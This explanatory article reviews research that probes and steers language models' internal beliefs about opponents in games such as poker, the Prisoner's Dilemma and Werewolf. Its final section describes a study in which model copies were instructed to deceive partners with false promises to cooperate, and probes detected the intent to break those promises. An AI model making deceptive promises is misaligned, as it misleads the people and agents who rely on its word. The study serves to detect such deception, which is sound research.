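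Llama chose the best action against the opponent's true type in 94% of the three-step games, more often than in the one-step games, even though the type was hardest to decode in the three-step games. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the model may have acted directly on the past moves and payoffs without representing the type.

The equilibria offer a simpler explanation for the high score. When an equilibrium involves randomising, each player's strategy gives the other the same average score for either action. In the paper's example prompt, the second type's equilibrium strategy is to play A 70% of the time, so either action earns the model 6.14 points on average and neither is a mistake. When the equilibrium doesn't involve randomising, the opponent always plays the same action, and the best reply is easy to find. The high score may therefore be weak evidence of how the model reasons.

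### Updating a belief with numbers

In the paper's one-step example, the first type plays A 28% of the time and the second type plays A 63% of the time. Suppose a player starts out thinking that the two types are equally likely. If the opponent plays A, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the second type by 0.63/0.28:

1 × 0.63/0.28 = 2.25, a probability of 2.25/3.25 ≈ 69%

If the opponent then plays B, the odds become

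2.25 × 0.37/0.72 ≈ 1.16, a probability of about 54%

On a logarithmic scale, these multiplications become additions. The first move adds log 2.25 ≈ 0.81 and the second subtracts about 0.67.

Sobotka and colleagues compared such ideal changes with the round-to-round changes in the decoded beliefs. The correlation between the two across many games is the Bayesian coherence coefficient, and the slope of the line relating them shows whether the changes are the right size. If a player's beliefs always changed half as much as they should, the correlation would be perfect but the slope would be 0.5. After the first A, that player would put the probability of the second type at 60% instead of 69%.

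In the early rounds, internal beliefs changed much more coherently than verbal ones, and Llama's slope was close to 1. By round 10 of the repeated games, the coefficient for internal beliefs had fallen to less than half its initial value, and Llama's slope was below 1. In the other two games, the coefficient had more than halved by the third turn. The ideal changes are less certain in those two games, because the researchers calculated them from the models' own probabilities for each bet or clue.

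One possible cause is that the activations encode the share of A moves so far instead of the accumulated evidence. The tenth move can change that share by at most ten percentage points, whereas a Bayesian gives it as much weight as the first. Uneven memory could also contribute, since in round 15, probes on Llama learned to decode the opponent's first and latest moves much faster than those in the middle.

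### Steering towards a different opponent

To test whether the decoded beliefs affect play, the researchers added the probes' weights to the model's activations. In poker, for example, they steered the model towards the belief that an opponent held a higher card. They compared its action probabilities with those from a game in which the opponent held such a card and bet accordingly. They counted steering as successful if it moved the model's probabilities closer to those from that game, which would happen half the time by chance.

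Steering succeeded in about 70% of trials in the repeated games, but in only close to 50% for gpt-oss in poker. It was also near chance in The Chameleon. The researchers had no trained direction to add in that game, so they used the vectors for the candidate words, which had already done poorly at decoding the secret word. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the models use a representation of the word.

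The 70% figure is evidence that the direction has some effect on play, but even a tiny shift towards the target counted as a success. The researchers also chose the steering strength that worked best on 50 separate trials, and they don't report a comparison with random directions. Correcting a driving policy's prediction about another car had a similarly unreliable effect on the policy's plan.

### What a best response would earn

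A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff given a belief about the opponent:

BR(b) = argmax_a Σ_a′ b(a′) u(a, a′)

Here b(a′) is the believed probability that the opponent plays a′, and u(a, a′) is the payoff from playing a against it. Suppose these are the model's payoffs:

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Model plays A | 2 | 8 |
| Model plays B | 6 | 3 |

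If a probe decodes a 60% chance that the opponent plays A, then A is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 points and B is worth 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.8, so B is the best response. If the true probability is 70%, B is still best, averaging 5.1 points compared with 3.8 for A. A rough estimate is often good enough because it only has to fall on the same side of 56% as the true probability, and at 56% the two actions are worth the same.

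In about 95% of games, a best response to the decoded belief would have scored higher than the model's own play. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a best response to the opponent's true strategy scores 100, Llama's own play scored 34.4. A best response to its decoded belief would have scored about 97.5, which captures 96.2% of the possible improvement.

These figures show that the models played badly, but not all of the loss comes from failing to use a belief about the opponent. The researchers drew the payoffs independently at random, so in half of the games one action scores higher whatever the opponent does. In the paper's example prompt, for instance, B scores 9.6 or 7.9 points and A scores 4.2 or 4.4. B is the right answer whatever the model believes about the opponent, so a model that plays A has failed to compare payoffs.

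Llama also had a bias towards the letter A. When A was the best response to the decoded belief, the model often gave A a probability above 90%, but it gave B a much lower probability when B was best. The bias remained when B was listed first, so it was towards the letter A and not the first option.

The payoff comparison also relies on the opponent's strategy, the only target for which the raw game record was nearly as informative as the activations. A player that simply counted past moves could have earned almost as much. The result therefore shows that the model played less well than the available information allowed, which would be true even if the model had no internal state that could be called a belief.

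### An unused belief, or no belief at all?

The results could mean that the model has an accurate belief about its opponent but fails to act on it, or that the probe extracts information the model does not use as a belief, such as traces of the opponent's past moves.

Sobotka and colleagues argue that the difference between a belief and information a probe can decode matters less than it seems. Every later component of a transformer starts by applying a linear map to the residual stream, so it can easily access anything a linear probe can read. If the model doesn't use that information, it fails to turn available information into good actions, whether or not the information counts as a belief. This is a fair definition of a gap, but it makes "belief" mean little more than "accessible information". The list of past moves in the prompt is also accessible, and nobody would call it a belief.

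The steering results favour the first reading, at least for the repeated games. The order in which information became decodable across Llama's layers also favours it. The opponent's type became much easier to decode around layer 30, and the model's next action became easier to predict in layers 35–40. We would expect this order if the type fed into the decision, but the evidence is only correlational.

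In another experiment, the researchers wrote the decoded beliefs into the prompt. This changed the models' play considerably but didn't consistently raise their payoffs. Stating the beliefs should have helped if the models had only failed to retrieve them, so the result suggests that retrieval isn't the main problem. The main problem may instead be calculating payoffs, which the models had to do without writing anything down. If so, poor play can't show whether the model itself held the decoded belief.

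### Ablating what a model encodes about its opponent

A study of the Prisoner's Dilemma shows how large the gap can be between what probes can decode from a model and what the model uses. In this game, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, probed Llama-3-8B for whether its opponent had been cooperating or defecting. The probes were 100% accurate at every layer. The researchers acknowledge that this result is trivial, because the opponent made the same move in every round of a given history.

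They then zeroed the five attention heads that attended most to the opponent's past moves. The probability of cooperating changed by only 0.041, compared with 0.220 when they removed all the heads in layer 10. Steering along a direction for the model's own cooperation changed it by about 0.6. Other heads may still carry the opponent's history into the decision, so the ablation doesn't prove that the model ignores it. But the direction that controlled the model's play represented its own next move, and the pattern disappeared when neutral labels replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect".

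The effects of an ablation can also build up, because each altered move becomes part of the history. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) replayed whole games to capture this in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*. Their players exchanged a non-binding message before each move, which reduced how often they switched actions from 63.8% to 18.9%, averaged over four small models, four games and six settings.

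In Qwen 2.5 7B and Falcon 3 7B, the researchers found a direction d that separated messages about mutual benefit from messages that put the sender first. They balanced the examples so that the partner's last move couldn't explain the difference. Then they removed the direction at every choice of action in the Prisoner's Dilemma:

h′ = h − (h · d)d

Players switched more often as a result, so the models' play depends on something along this direction. It could be the partner's apparent intention, the tone of the message or the model's own plan. Testing whether the removal also changes the model's prediction of its partner's next move would help separate these possibilities.

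### Beliefs that change during written reasoning

The three open models in the main strategic-play experiments chose their moves without writing out their reasoning. Sobotka and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing first. They could study only these two models' answers, because the activations aren't public. In almost all scenarios, the two models' stated beliefs were much more accurate than those of the open models. They also lost Bayesian coherence more slowly and showed little letter bias. GPT-5.4 mini, which didn't reason in writing, had a much smaller gap than the open models. A best response to its stated belief would have raised its payoff in 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of those with three.

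Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, followed a belief about an opponent through the reasoning itself. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 played the Prisoner's Dilemma against five fixed opponents. After each sentence of its reasoning, the researchers interrupted a copy and read the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers about the opponent's type and its own next move. This is closer to a verbal belief than to a probe of the activations. The table shows how often the model identified its opponent, and the probability it gave to the best action, before and after reasoning:

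| Opponent | Identified, before | Identified, after | Best action, before | Best action, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Moves at random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Cooperates until the model defects, then always defects | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Copies the model's last move | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

Changes in the model's belief about its opponent tended to come before changes in its intended action. But a model can play well against a random opponent without identifying it, because defecting is the best move and also what the model usually does when uncertain.

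Reasoning made the model play worse against the opponent that copied its last move. In 94.6% of the rounds that ended with the wrong identification, the model had reached the right one earlier and then abandoned it. Some of these errors were unavoidable because the prompt showed only the last ten rounds. After ten rounds of mutual defection, an opponent that copies can't be distinguished from one that always defects.

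Reasoning can also improve a model's actions without making its decoded beliefs more accurate. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a maze with a key, a locked door and no other agents. After reasoning, the model's actions fit its decoded beliefs and inferred preferences better, and the measured gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268. But the accuracy of probes for its exact location also fell, from 34.8% to 13.1%. A gap between decoded beliefs and actions can therefore occur even without other players.

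### Stated beliefs about other players

More capable models may connect their beliefs and decisions more closely. In *Werewolf*, a game of hidden roles, most players try to identify the werewolf among them. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models transcripts of such games and asked each one 16 questions about whether a certain player was the werewolf. Some asked for a probability, while others asked for a decision, such as whether to vote that player out. The researchers then tried to explain all the answers with a single number z, the model's inferred degree of belief:

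logit P(yes to decision j) = α_j + β_j · logit(z)

The logit of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), and α_j and β_j are fitted separately for each decision.

In *Werewolf* and two tasks without opponents, a belief inferred from some of a model's answers predicted its other answers well for the most capable models. The predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80–95% of the time, where chance is 50%. Weaker models were much less consistent. This is good evidence that a belief about another player's role can summarise a model's choices, but it comes entirely from the models' answers and doesn't show where a model encodes the role or whether its votes would win games.

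Knowing what another player wants can also fail to help. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car sale. When the researchers told only the seller what the buyer cared about, the buyer got a better deal and the seller a worse one than when neither side knew the other's priorities. The models' reasoning often mentioned the other side's priorities early on, but the prompt had listed them, so the models didn't have to infer them. The models acted on the other side's wishes without reliably asking for something in return.

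*Readable Minds* (2026) reports that language models playing poker built detailed descriptions of their opponents only when they had memory that carried over between hands. This evidence is also behavioural.

### A player's own intentions

Probes for a player's own plans can look similar to probes for its model of someone else. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had copies of Gemma-3-12B play the Prisoner's Dilemma and send each other messages, and instructed some of the copies to deceive. In rounds where a deceptive player had promised to cooperate, they probed it for whether it intended to.

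The probe perfectly separated promises the player intended to keep from those it did not, with an AUC of 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier that used information from the prompt, such as past moves and the player's instructions, reached 0.76. However, the player intended to keep only 25 of the 1,261 promises in the sample. The researchers also took the activations at the point where the player declared its move, so the probe may just have detected the move the player was about to declare.

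The probe detects what the deceiver intends but doesn't measure what its partner expects. To study the partner's expectations, researchers could probe the partner's activations after it receives the promise and before it sees the deceiver's move. The baseline would have to include the deceiver's past moves, because a player that has broken its last five promises will probably break the next one.
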